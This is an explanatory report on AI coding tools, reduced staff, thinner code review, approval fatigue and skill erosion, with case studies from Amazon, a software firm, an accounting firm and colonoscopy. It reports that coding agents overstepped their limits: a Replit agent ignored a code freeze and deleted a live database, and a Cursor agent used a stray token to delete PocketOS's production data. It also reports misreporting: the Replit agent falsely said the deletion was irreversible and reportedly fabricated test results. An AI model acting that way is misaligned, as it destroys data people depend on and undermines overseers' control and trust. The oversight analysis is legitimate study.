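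The engineers and the company could both be right. In a hypothetical team of twenty engineers handling forty Sev2s a week, each engineer handles two. If the company dismisses eight of them and the number of incidents stays the same, the remaining twelve handle more than three each. Their days are noticeably worse, but an executive looking at the total would see no change. The total may still rise later, because engineers with more incidents to close have less time to find out why they happened.

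If the pattern of incidents began in the third quarter of 2025, the October job cuts can't have started it, though they could have made it worse. The use of AI tools was spreading over the same months, so any rise in incidents might come from a larger number of changes, the tools themselves or the smaller staff. Some failures were unrelated to AI tools or job cuts. The AWS outage of October 2025 that took down Fortnite, Reddit and many other services came from an error in the Domain Name System, which translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use.

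It also matters who left. Middle managers, who bore most of the October cuts, probably spend less time than engineers on fixing incidents, though they may know which team owns which system. Amazon is also still recruiting, and in *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*, Newton interviewed the head of the cloud division about taking on interns and junior employees. New hires eventually help with the workload, but until then they need supervision from the same senior staff who answer alerts and check changes.

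Amazon could determine whether job cuts or AI tools contributed to its outages. It would need to track, for each team and week since early 2025, the incidents at each level of severity, the changes released, the engineers available to respond and the time from first alert to full recovery. If incidents per change rose more in teams that lost many people than in similar teams that lost few, the cuts probably contributed. If the rise followed each team's adoption of AI tools, the tools would be the more likely cause. Recovery times are especially important because recovery is the step that needs the most people. Nobody outside the company knows whether a larger team would have ended the 13-hour interruption much sooner.

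Amazon probably has most of these figures, because it formally reviews its incidents in a process called Correction of Error, but it has little reason to publish them. Until it does, the claim that the job cuts made outages worse is plausible but supported only by a handful of employees' accounts.

### Why senior review has a limit

Other companies will be tempted to introduce a sign-off rule, whether or not Amazon ever had one. Wharton's analysis recommends senior review for AI-assisted changes that affect revenue, compliance or customers. Such a rule is easy to write, but it creates more work with every change the AI helps to produce.

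Suppose a company has ten senior engineers who must approve every AI-assisted change. Junior staff submit 200 changes a week and each takes 30 minutes to check carefully, so each senior engineer spends 10 hours a week on checking. Then AI tools double the output to 400 changes, and two senior engineers leave. The remaining eight must now spend 25 hours a week each. Most of this increase comes from the extra changes, which alone would have raised the load to 20 hours each. Losing two senior engineers alone would have raised it to 12.5.

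Those seniors also design systems, respond to incidents and teach junior colleagues. If they can each spare only the 10 hours they used to spend on review, they have 80 hours for 400 changes. They can give each change 12 minutes, or check 160 properly and leave the other 240 waiting or unchecked. A manager who checks only that every change is signed off will prefer the 12-minute reviews, because the problem then doesn't appear in the records.

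Even a thorough review can miss problems, because the reviewer sees the change a colleague proposes but often not the advice that led to it. In the wiki incident, a senior engineer might have caught the problem, but only if she knew that the page was out of date. If she were in a hurry, she would be less likely to ask where the idea came from.

In May 2025, TechSpot's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line* reported that many engineers were spending less time on ideas and more on validating AI-generated code, so much so that some felt like bystanders. A post on AWS's blog for executives warns that AI coding assistants will overwhelm companies' delivery pipelines (the checks and steps between writing code and releasing it). Another post on the blog advises companies whose productivity has risen to consider hiring more developers.

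### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the same problem at another company, an unnamed mid-sized software firm. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it makes it part of the product. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, and accounted for company-wide trends by using colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months as a comparison group.

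The firm reached its target in the tenth month. Developers went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Using their more conservative model, the researchers attribute only part of that increase to AI, a gain of about 1.5 times. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI. The extra pull requests weren't trivial, since the median size grew from 35 lines to 61 and the share of tiny ones fell.

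Total pull requests rose 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share reviewed by automated AI tools rose from about 19% to about 84% and overtook human review within months. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment dropped from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer commented on roughly three pull requests a month throughout, but approved twice as many without comment as before.

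A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing to say. But the pattern looks like the 12-minute choice in the invented company, and it wasn't confined to AI-authored changes. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, AI-authored ones were as likely as others to get a human review. They received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. Reviewers seem to have been at least as careful with AI's work as with other code, and to have run out of time for code in general.

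A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier one, usually because it broke something. Across the company, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, and developers did not produce a higher share of them after adopting AI. In the week or two after an AI-authored change, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. This is the best available evidence against the view that thinner human review leads directly to broken software. Much of the old review may have caught little, or the automated reviewers may have caught enough.

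The finding has limits that are directly relevant to Amazon. Reverts and quick fixes are crude measures, and He and colleagues point out that they miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems. A revert also depends on somebody noticing the fault, so an error that raises no alarm, like the wholesaler's credit notes, would not change the rate. The rate also doesn't show the workload, because the number of reverts grows with the total number of pull requests even when their share stays constant. Their model implies that reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests.

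Code review also serves to teach employees how the system works, which the revert rate doesn't measure. When nearly a third of changes go into the product without a second person reading them, fewer employees can explain that code during an overnight incident. If the author used AI to write it, perhaps nobody can explain it quickly. The firm could go without that understanding for a year or two before an incident required it. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

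The study covered a single company, where conditions favoured AI coding tools. The company did not limit spending on them and had many new repositories (the stores in which programmers keep code). In repositories created before 2022, the gain in output was about 12% and not statistically significant, compared with 44% in newer ones. A business with a lot of old software, as Amazon's retail site presumably has, might see a smaller increase in code changes. It might also find each change harder to check, though the study did not examine that.

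### Amazon's new guidelines for engineers

Amazon has since begun to discourage its engineers, at least on paper, from "tokenmaxxing", which means using AI as much as possible to look productive. Tokens are the units in which providers measure AI use. The company circulated the new guidelines internally in September 2026 and published them on 27 October, according to The Indian Express's *Amazon discourages employees from ‘tokenmaxxing’ as AI usage drives up costs*. In May it had shut down an internal leaderboard after finding that employees were running up token counts to climb it. Some had done so with MeshClaw, an internal agent that can deploy code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*.

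Distinguished engineer Terk Terkowitz, who wrote the guidelines, calls measures such as token consumption, AI adoption, code changes and code reviews "deeply flawed" when managers detach them from results. He wants Amazon to judge engineers by long-term outcomes. He sensibly includes code reviews, because rewarding people for the number they complete encourages them to approve code without comment.

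Engineers whose work doesn't benefit from current AI tools may now say so, since Terkowitz calls that "a finding, not a failing". An engineer who doubts a tool's advice can ignore it more safely than one whose manager is watching her token count. But it's unclear how much safer she is, because Amazon still wants AI at the centre of software engineering. *亚马逊：在 AI 时代考核一名工程师，应看业务价值而非 AI 使用量*, a more detailed account from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that managers are to find out why the lowest-using tenth of teams use AI so little, and to check whether the highest-using tenth really deliver faster. According to the same account, Amazon has observed that people and teams who didn't adopt AI, or didn't raise their output, have fallen behind. An engineer who reads that may decide to keep her usage up.

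Business Today's *Amazon says using more AI does not make engineers more productive* reports that Marc Brooker, a vice president at AWS, told CNBC that Amazon looks at "feature velocity", which includes product launches and successful changes to live systems. Counting only successful changes is better than counting all of them, because a team gets no credit for a change that causes an outage. But a change can work for months even if only its author understands it, and the measure gives managers no reason to set aside time for review. The emphasis is still on speed. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) describes an AWS team called Velocity Labs that took a new AI model from concept to public release in less than a week. In the month that Amazon published the guidelines, it also let go fewer than 1,000 more white-collar workers, most of them in the retail business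 whose website had failed in March.

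## Coding agents that deleted company data, and who could stop them

Amazon has not published its records of the Kiro incident, but the heads of two small businesses have publicly described how a coding agent deleted their data. Jason Lemkin lost a database in July 2025 while building an app with an agent from Replit, an online platform for writing and running software. In April 2026 an agent deleted the database of Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, which car rental firms use for bookings. Both men got their data back, but neither had a chance to stop the deletion.

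### Replit and the SaaStr database

Lemkin is an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people who sell software by subscription. He was trying out "vibe coding", in which a person describes the software and an AI system writes it. According to Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had worked with the agent for nine days on a front end (the screens people use) for a database of business contacts. The app and its database ran on Replit, and the agent could change both.

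Lemkin then told the agent to freeze the code, meaning that it should change nothing. He discovered the data loss himself when he returned to the project. According to Fortune (2025), the lost records covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The published accounts don't say how long he was away or how long the deletion took.

A freeze of this kind is only a request. The agent still had access to the live database, so the data was safe only as long as the agent complied. Lemkin knew that it often didn't. In his post about the deletion, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, he wrote of the agent "constantly ignoring code freezes". He kept using the agent anyway, perhaps because an unwanted change to a web page is easy to fix.

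The agent also told Lemkin that it could not undo the deletion, and he seems to have believed it. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier checkpoint and also reverses database changes. The passage refers to the "development environment", so a user might reasonably have doubted that it covered live data, but it was a better guide than the agent's answer. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists fabricated test results and fake data among the agent's other reported faults. Replit recovered the database, so the lasting damage was small, but in the meantime Lemkin had been relying on the agent that deleted the data to explain what had happened.

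### PocketOS and Railway

The PocketOS deletion did more harm because other businesses relied on the data. It happened on the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, and Crane gave his account about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent worked inside Cursor, a code editor, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found mismatched login details. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's software.

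To do this, it needed an API token, a long password that programs use to give each other commands. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, without knowing that it could also be used to delete storage. Railway's system deleted the volume, which held the live data, in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes, but the deletion was already complete. Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they seemed to be gone as well. PocketOS restored its newest other copy, which was three months old. On Saturday morning people came to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from Stripe payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Stripe was still billing new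 customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database, and he expected this to take weeks to fix.

Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and Tom's Hardware both report that the data was recovered. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer sets up backups. The copies had therefore existed all along, but for more than 30 hours Railway couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover anything. Presumably somebody at PocketOS still had to merge the recovered data with whatever the rental firms had entered since Saturday.

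Crane and Railway disagree about how much access Railway's tokens give. Crane writes that every token is "effectively root", able to do anything in the account. Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project or environment, though he concedes that users could most easily end up with one that was too powerful. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because most of the tokens Abdelwahab lists limit where a program can act but not what it can do there. PocketOS needed a token to manage the domains of its live services, so even a narrower one might have let the agent delete the live volume. Neither side is neutral, since Crane had customers to answer to and had contacted lawyers, while Railway was promoting a tool that connects AI agents to its service.

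Crane emphasizes the agent's "confession", in which it listed the safety rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because a language model asked to explain an action writes a plausible explanation that may not match the cause. Cursor and PocketOS had both given the agent rules against destructive commands, but the agent ran one anyway. Crane soundly concludes that a rule in a prompt is only advice, and that companies have to enforce limits in the token system and in the service that carries out the command. Lemkin's experience with the freeze supports this conclusion.

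### When the damage takes seconds

At the wholesaler, a clerk who suspends the agent late still prevents further losses, but stopping an agent after it has deleted data does not save that data. To stop the PocketOS agent in time, someone would have had to read the command, realise that the volume belonged to the live system and interrupt the agent, all within nine seconds. They would also have had to be watching a routine job in a test environment, which few people would do.

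People can therefore only limit the agent's access beforehand and repair the damage afterwards. Limiting access requires someone who knows which credentials exist, where they are stored and what each allows. Nobody at PocketOS knew that the domain token could delete storage, and the role in the December AWS outage apparently had broader permissions than it needed. Checking permissions is dull work for an experienced engineer, and it is probably among the first tasks to slip when a team shrinks, because skipping it causes no immediate problem.

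A useful backup is stored apart from the original data, can't be reached with the same credential, and has been tested by trying to restore the system from it. If PocketOS had exported its database every night to another provider under a separate password, it would have lost at most a day of bookings, even if Railway had recovered nothing.

Crane could also rebuild some of the bookings without a backup, because he knew that traces of each one remained in Stripe, calendars and emails. A new employee, or one who had let an agent build the Stripe connection and never looked at it, might not have known where to start.

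Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, during which the customer can undo it, so Crane's ten-minute reaction would have been quick enough. But the window for a deletion on Friday afternoon closes on Sunday afternoon, before most offices reopen. Companies can also take far longer to notice a problem. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents only a week after it had ended. A delay also doesn't help with actions that can't wait or can't be reversed, such as emailing a customer.

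Crane wants services to go further and require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a code sent by text message. This would probably have worked at PocketOS, because a request to delete live data during a test would have surprised whoever received it. It works less well if the person confirming gets such requests all day.

### Why developers approve without looking and lose track

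Approval fatigue sets in when people have to approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) attributes it to how companies build agents, which repeatedly ask for permission to continue. Suppose a developer approves 100 requests a day and one in 2,000 is dangerous. She would see a dangerous one about once every four working weeks, and it would look much like the nearly 2,000 harmless ones she approved before it.

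She also wants the agent to finish her task while having to judge whether each step is correct, safe and likely to have side effects. To judge the steps, she would need to read material such as the agent's reasoning, its plans, the tools it picks and the settings it gives them, but the agent produces this faster than she can read it. She soon loses track of what the agent is doing, much like the participants in Endsley and Kiris's experiment.

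For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, all but one of whom used agents several times a week. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative. The researchers suspect that this was because developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Developers who did catch a problem midway often relied on indirect signs, such as an unusually long run, and a nine-second deletion gives no such sign. One developer found that an agent didn't get back on track after a correction and had to stop it and start again with a new prompt.

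They put more effort into preparation. Many planned the work with the agent and split it into small pieces they could test separately. One developer kept a deny list, which names things the agent must never delete. Another had left the default settings unchanged, and a third used an agent that a different team had set up. So even among experienced users, the protection that matters most against a fast deletion depends on personal habit.

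Reviewing the agent's finished code is difficult because the developer didn't write it. One developer described their understanding of such code as "very surface level" and had spent a good deal of time on a change as small as a font size. Each time the agent fixes a fault, the developer feels obliged to read everything again, since the agent may have changed other parts as well. To cope, developers take shortcuts, such as skimming the agent's summaries, treating its plan as a true record of what it did, or taking passing tests as proof that the code is right. They also trust the agent most where they know least. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, because the lines "looked legit".

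Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that these shortcuts are necessary because the systems produce too much to check. This seems fair for ordinary code, which can usually be fixed later, but each shortcut can fail. A plan doesn't show what happened if the agent departs from it, as the PocketOS agent did when it went looking for a token. Test results are worthless if the agent invents them, as Replit's reportedly did.

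Some developers are stricter. One reads and approves every line because colleagues make decisions that rely on knowing exactly how the code works. Others let an agent "run wild" on a prototype, where a mistake does little harm. Lemkin's project fell between the two because it was an experiment connected to a live database. Someone who works on prototypes all week may not notice when a project starts using real data.

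The interviews record what people say they do, and 12 of the 17 people interviewed worked at Microsoft, which employs the researchers and sells its own coding agent. Developers have since begun to give agents longer tasks, for which quick glances are less adequate. A similarly small survey in *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on adjusting how much freedom a coding agent has, is consistent with the interviews. Of 21 experienced users, 12 worried about losing their own understanding of the codebase and 13 about subtle bugs that pass review. But 11 wanted the agent to check in only at key milestones, and two more only when something risky or unexpected came up. That preference is reasonable, but an agent that doesn't recognise a deletion as risky won't check in before making it.

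Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They apply Bainbridge's argument about lost skill to AI agents and extend it to critical thinking. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired people approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, AI developers treat those approvals as a sign of quality, and training on them produces more such summaries.

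Mitchell and colleagues' position paper has no new data, and its feedback loop is a hypothesis. Passi co-wrote both this paper and the interview study, so the interviews are not fully independent support for the argument. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent acts. This is a good answer for deletions but a weaker one for unreleased code, which a developer can still judge like a search result.

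Their remedies include asking for approval only when an action needs human judgement, and grouping related changes into one review. They also suggest planting errors in the agent's output to test whether reviewers still catch them. A company could watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could then use the data to rate employees, which would encourage reviewers to spend longer on changes without reading them more closely.

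### How many organisations could halt an AI system

Surveys suggest that many organisations haven't worked out how they would stop an AI system. ISACA (2026) polled more than 3,400 people in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology, and 56% didn't know how quickly they could halt one in a security incident. Another 32% thought they could do it within an hour, and 7% thought it would take longer. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so being able to stop a system within an hour is only reassuring for slower kinds of harm.

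People who answer "don't know" may still work at companies that can stop their AI systems, since an auditor may be unaware of a switch that the operations team uses every month. But whoever notices the fault has to know whom to call. In the fuller results, ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 39% didn't know whether they had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. A commentary on ISACA's site argues that a company needs to decide who owns the system, who may halt it and what to fall back on, and then test the procedure.

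In the same poll, 36% said people approve most of the AI's actions before they happen, and 20% didn't know how people oversee AI decisions at their organisation. Because of approval fatigue, people may check less than the 36% figure implies. ISACA sells AI courses and credentials, so it benefits from findings that organisations are unprepared.

Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) surveyed 3,235 leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025, from directors to top executives, who were directly involved in their company's AI projects. Only 21% reported a mature model for governing AI agents, while 74% expected to use agents at least moderately within two years. At the time, 23% were using agents at least moderately, which makes the 21% less alarming, since a company with no agents has little need to govern them. Deloitte doesn't say how many of the companies using agents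 had a mature governance model. Respondents also rated their own companies' maturity, and people who run AI projects may rate it generously.

A short Deloitte article about the result describes mature governance as clear limits on what agents may decide, real-time monitoring, and records of everything they do. Limits might have prevented the problem at PocketOS, and records would have helped the company understand what had happened. The description leaves out recovery, which PocketOS and its customers spent the weekend on.

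For its *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), McKinsey surveyed about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026 and scored them on a four-level scale. Only about a third reached level three or higher in governing agents. Nearly 60% named gaps in knowledge and training as the main barrier to responsible AI practices, up from about 50% a year earlier.

McKinsey also reports that confidence in responding to AI incidents has fallen, but this rests on very few cases. Around 8% of organisations had an incident, which would be about 40, and the "almost 60 percent" with a poor view of their response includes those who called it satisfactory. Deloitte and McKinsey both sell advice on AI governance, so they gain clients when executives conclude that their own company's governance is immature. Three organisations found similar gaps, which is some reassurance, though all three have an interest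 in finding them.

In a separate McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, about two in ten organisations were scaling up coding agents, rising to 31% among those with at least $1 billion in revenue (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Almost a third of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy some software because it could build it with such tools. A company that builds its own software this way also has to repair it. Lemkin and Crane both got their data back because staff at another company could recover it.

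## An accounting firm that switched off its automation

In 2015 a Finnish accounting firm stopped using a program that calculated accounting and tax figures for its clients' buildings and machinery. Its accountants then found that they couldn't do the work by hand, even though they still had their jobs and some of them had done it before the program was introduced. Like Lemkin and Crane, the firm had to call in another company, though it had lost an ability rather than data.

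In November 2016, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues were interviewing 13 people at the firm about automation in general when three experienced accountants mentioned that they were struggling without the program. The researchers first described the case in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), after 18 interviews. They continued interviewing until September 2020, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), their fuller account, draws on 25 interviews with 16 people. Thirteen worked at the firm, two at the company that made the program and one at the national association of accounting firms. The researchers gave everyone a pseudonym and call the firm AccComp. It has nearly 1,000 employees, and the unit they studied keeps the books for other companies, including energy companies with a lot of equipment.

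### What the program did

Fixed assets are things a company uses for years, such as buildings, cars and machines. Depreciation spreads their cost over those years. In Finland, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the depreciation it deducts for tax. Suppose a company depreciates a machine by €20,000 a year in its accounts but only €15,000 for tax. After three years the two values differ by €15,000, and an accountant has to record that difference correctly each year. Otherwise, errors build up across assets and years and become hard to trace. The law changes often and contains little practical guidance, so accountants learn the work mainly by doing it.

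From 2008 the program did most of this for AccComp. (According to the 2018 paper, the firm used it for over a decade, but the later chronology is more detailed.) Accountants entered an asset's price and a depreciation method. The program calculated the depreciation, allocated the differences between accounts and tax, and printed a report that matched the official tax form. The report often included answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. The program followed fixed rules and didn't learn from data. Its maker updated it whenever the law changed, and accountants could press F1 to see how it had reached a result.

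### What went wrong without it

The managers dropped the program because they wanted one standard system for the whole company, not because it was faulty. The system they chose had no functions for fixed assets. The accountants asked for some, but they couldn't list everything they needed because they didn't know everything the old program did. One feature the firm left out as a "luxury" turned out to be the one that allocated the depreciation differences.

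For up to two years, nobody allocated them. Some months after the switch, the tax office and clients began asking why balance sheets didn't match, and one client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. Accountants are legally responsible for the tax reports they prepare, and misconduct can lead to a higher tax bill for the company or, in extreme cases, prison for the accountant. One of AccComp's accountants believed the firm would have faced sanctions if it hadn't corrected the errors.

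Few people still understood the work. AccComp had made one accountant the "key user" of the program, responsible for attending outside courses and teaching colleagues what they covered. The key user disliked the decision to drop the program and left soon afterwards. The head of the unit, whom the researchers call Carol, knew fixed-asset accounting well and was surprised to find that her accountants no longer did. When she asked one of them where certain numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the program's report. AccComp eventually hired consultants from the program's maker, who reconstructed the missing differences in a spreadsheet and produced correct tax reports.

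The accountants lacked the skill for different reasons. One, called Sue, had 15 years at the firm and long experience with fixed assets, but her skill had decayed and she had forgotten how to do parts of the work. Her colleague Amy had never formed the skill. She had started around the time the program arrived and had not learned to do the work by hand. No one could have seen this difference in their work while the program ran.

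Outsiders noticed the fault, and the program's maker understood it. AccComp easily stopped the system because it had chosen the date itself. Although this gave it more warning than a company gets when software fails, it still wasn't ready to restore the work.

### How the accountants relearned the work

The old program was still installed and held the records of longstanding clients. The accountants looked up how it had handled past cases, copied its forms into Excel and tried to work out its rules from the results. This helped with the simpler cases. They also studied the law and the program's manual, asked colleagues in other departments, and solved problems together. The firm held workshops on example cases and sent the accountants to courses at the Chamber of Commerce, this time making attendance compulsory. The accountants wrote down what they learned in manuals for new colleagues.

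By the middle of 2017, about two years after the switch, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. Relearning took a lot of working time. One accountant who used to do mostly basic bookkeeping and some fixed assets now spent most of her time on fixed assets and disliked it. AccComp also began to automate the repetitive parts of the work again in its new system. Carol changed the team leader's role so that accountants would try to solve problems among themselves before asking him.

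The firm tried all the remedies at once, so it is hard to say which one worked. The old records were probably important, since they gave the accountants thousands of correct answers to compare with their own. Runyon (2026), in *How accountants learn judgment in the age of AI*, similarly recommends that beginners practise on simulated cases, because they no longer pick up judgment by working alongside others. Runyon writes for an institute run by Thomson Reuters, which sells software to accountants.

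### How trust in the program led to lost skill

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss as a set of vicious circles. A firm can lighten the burden of fixed-asset accounting in two ways. Its accountants can get good at the work, which takes years of attention and repetition, or they can hand it to software, which helps at once. The researchers compare using the software to drinking coffee when you are short of sleep, which relieves the symptom and so makes you less likely to deal with the cause.

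AccComp's accountants had good reasons to trust the program. It hardly ever made a mistake, it could handle almost any case, and the tax office didn't complain. Its explanations also reassured them. Because they could press F1 to see how a figure was calculated, they felt no need to check and rarely did.

Because they trusted the program, the accountants then stopped following how it arrived at its results. They also let their own knowledge lapse. Amy remembered tuning out during internal training because the program would take account of any new rule anyway. Finally, they stopped checking the output and sent reports to the tax office unexamined. When officials asked questions, an accountant called Mary pasted in the program's prepared answers. Inattention made the accountants forget what they knew and kept them from learning what was new. As their knowledge shrank, the work would have been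 harder without the program, so they depended on it more.

Managers contributed to a second vicious circle. The program freed time, so the unit got more done with the same staff, and managers saw no reason to pay for maintaining a skill that nobody seemed to need. Only the key user had to attend outside courses. The firm encouraged the others to go but never tested what they knew.

Each lapse also made the others harder to notice. If Sue had recalculated one report a year by hand, she would have discovered that she was forgetting how. But an accountant who skips the checks doesn't find this out, and one who hasn't followed the changes in the law doesn't know which figures to doubt. In Bainbridge's account of automated plants, operators discover their lost skill when the machine fails. AccComp's program worked for seven years, so no failure revealed the loss. Sue told the researchers that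 there had been no danger "because [it] worked".

She had a point, because if AccComp had kept the program, losing those skills might never have harmed it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues agree that people can safely forget skills that have become obsolete. The team leader, who was angry about the decision, still said that margins in outsourced accounting were too thin for so much manual work.

AccComp needed people who knew what the program did, both to do the calculations and to decide whether to drop the program and what to demand of its replacement. Without them, it also depended on the program's maker, which could have used that position to raise its prices. But skill loss explains only part of the trouble, since a firm with excellent accountants can also botch a change of software. AccComp's managers could have paid the maker for a complete list of the program's functions before switching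 it off, and then somebody might have spotted the missing allocations in time.

### Why the staff numbers showed nothing

When a company cuts jobs, outsiders can question the number, as the union did with the 45 roles at Commonwealth Bank. The researchers describe no job cuts at AccComp. The accountants kept the same titles and had more years of service. The unit got more work done, and the tax office had fewer questions. A manager looking at any of these measures would have concluded that the team was getting stronger.

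When the key user resigned, the firm lost much of what it still knew about fixed assets, because it had organised its training around one expert. This approach is cheap, but it works only as long as the expert stays.

The wholesaler could make the same mistake without dismissing anyone, by moving nine of its twelve clerks to other departments and counting on bringing them back if the agent failed. It would appear to have nine clerks in reserve for as long as they stayed. But after several years, most would need retraining before they could help, and the replacements for any who had left might never have processed an invoice.

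Keeping the staff was still valuable because AccComp's accountants knew its clients and the basics of their profession, and they could ask each other for help. A firm that had dismissed them would have had to find new people before training them.

Managers could have detected the loss with little effort. Skill is hard to measure, so Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest looking for warning signs, such as people no longer examining the output or knowing what the software is doing. Carol's question about the tax report tested for this. She asked it after the program had gone, but it would have worked just as well in 2012.

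### How far the case applies elsewhere

Only four of the people interviewed had lost skill themselves, and they described the loss from memory. Nobody tested them before or after, whereas a later study of endoscopy measured doctors' performance.

The accountants wanted the program back, so they had a reason to stress how hard the manual work was. The missing allocations are firmer evidence, because the tax office and clients noticed the mismatches themselves.

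Rinta-Kahila and colleagues presented their explanation to four people at two other accounting companies in late 2022 and early 2023 to see whether it made sense elsewhere. All four found it convincing and said their colleagues already discussed the problem. This shows that practitioners recognise the description, but not that anyone at their companies had lost a skill.

Other studies of business software disagree about whether it erodes skill. Some found that it does, one found no such effect, and another found that employees knew less about the task but more about the system. In the 2018 paper, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that the studies disagree partly because the loss stays hidden while the software runs. That may be true, but the same explanation could be used to dismiss any study that found no loss. Having people do the work without the software would settle the question.

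It is also unclear how well a case about rule-based software applies to AI. Recovery would probably be harder with an AI agent, because the accountants could work out the old program's rules from its results, and an agent may not follow fixed rules. On the other hand, people have a reason to keep checking a system that makes visible mistakes, and AccComp's program was so reliable that the accountants had almost no reason to check it. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), a mathematical model of a firm that keeps workers as a backup for AI, assumes, as Bainbridge argued, that more reliable automation leaves people less practice. If the model is right, today's error-prone agents may damage skills less than more reliable future ones.

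*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) presents another model, which covers the return to working without AI. In this model, adopting AI takes no effort, but returning to independent work requires rebuilding lost skill, which gets harder the longer someone has used AI. A group's ability to return depends more on the people who never used AI or only recently started than on the group's average skill. This fits AccComp, where recovery would have been easier if the key user had stayed. Neither model is evidence that skills decline in practice, and the second paper notes that researchers have rarely measured how people lose skills they already had.

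Later work that cites the Finnish case doesn't necessarily add evidence either. *AI Debris* (2026) relies on the 2018 paper for its claim that removing an AI system doesn't restore the human ability it displaced. A forthcoming teaching case, *Navigating the Challenges of Cognitive Automation*, is by the same researchers.

At the Spanish bank Santander's AI lab, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose that companies estimate such losses before they automate a role. Their protocol scores each role from 0 to 1 on four risks, including the loss of tacit knowledge, which is the judgment people acquire through experience and can't fully write down. The formula for that risk is

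$$TKE = 0.4\,(1-\kappa) + 0.3\,IR + 0.3\,CM$$

where κ is how far people can write the knowledge down as rules, IR is how irreversible its loss would be, and CM is how critical it is. At 0.70 or above, the company keeps the human role.

AccComp's case shows a weakness in this formula. An assessor might well have given fixed-asset accounting a high κ, since a software company had already turned it into rules. With κ at 1, the score can't exceed 0.6, however critical the knowledge and however irreversible its loss, so the role would pass this test. It might still fail the resilience test, which measures whether people could do the work manually if the system failed. But in the researchers' own example, a loan-approval role with no manual fallback scores about 0.61 and passes that test too. The weights and thresholds are the lab's judgment, not official bank policy, and a company could tighten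 them. It would still have to find out whether its staff can do the work by hand, and until 2015 AccComp's managers would probably have said that theirs could.

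## Endoscopists working without AI after getting used to it

Clinics record what doctors find when they examine a patient's bowel, which gives better evidence of the doctors' skill than there was for AccComp's accountants. In 2025, researchers used Polish records to compare how well experienced doctors worked without AI before and after they got used to having it.

### Colonoscopy and the adenoma detection rate

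In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a flexible tube with a camera through the patient's large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly pulling the tube out. The doctor mainly looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and can usually remove them on the spot. Adenomas can be only a few millimetres wide, and even good endoscopists miss some.

When a doctor misses a polyp, neither the doctor nor the patient knows. Clinics therefore watch the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. The rate depends on the patients as well as the doctor. In the Polish records it was 35.6% for people aged 60 or over and 14.8% for younger ones. But patients whose doctors have higher rates get fewer cancers later. GI & Hepatology News' *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate* describes Dutch screening data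 in which good colonoscopies still protected people after more than four years. This suggests that some late cancers grow from polyps a doctor missed.

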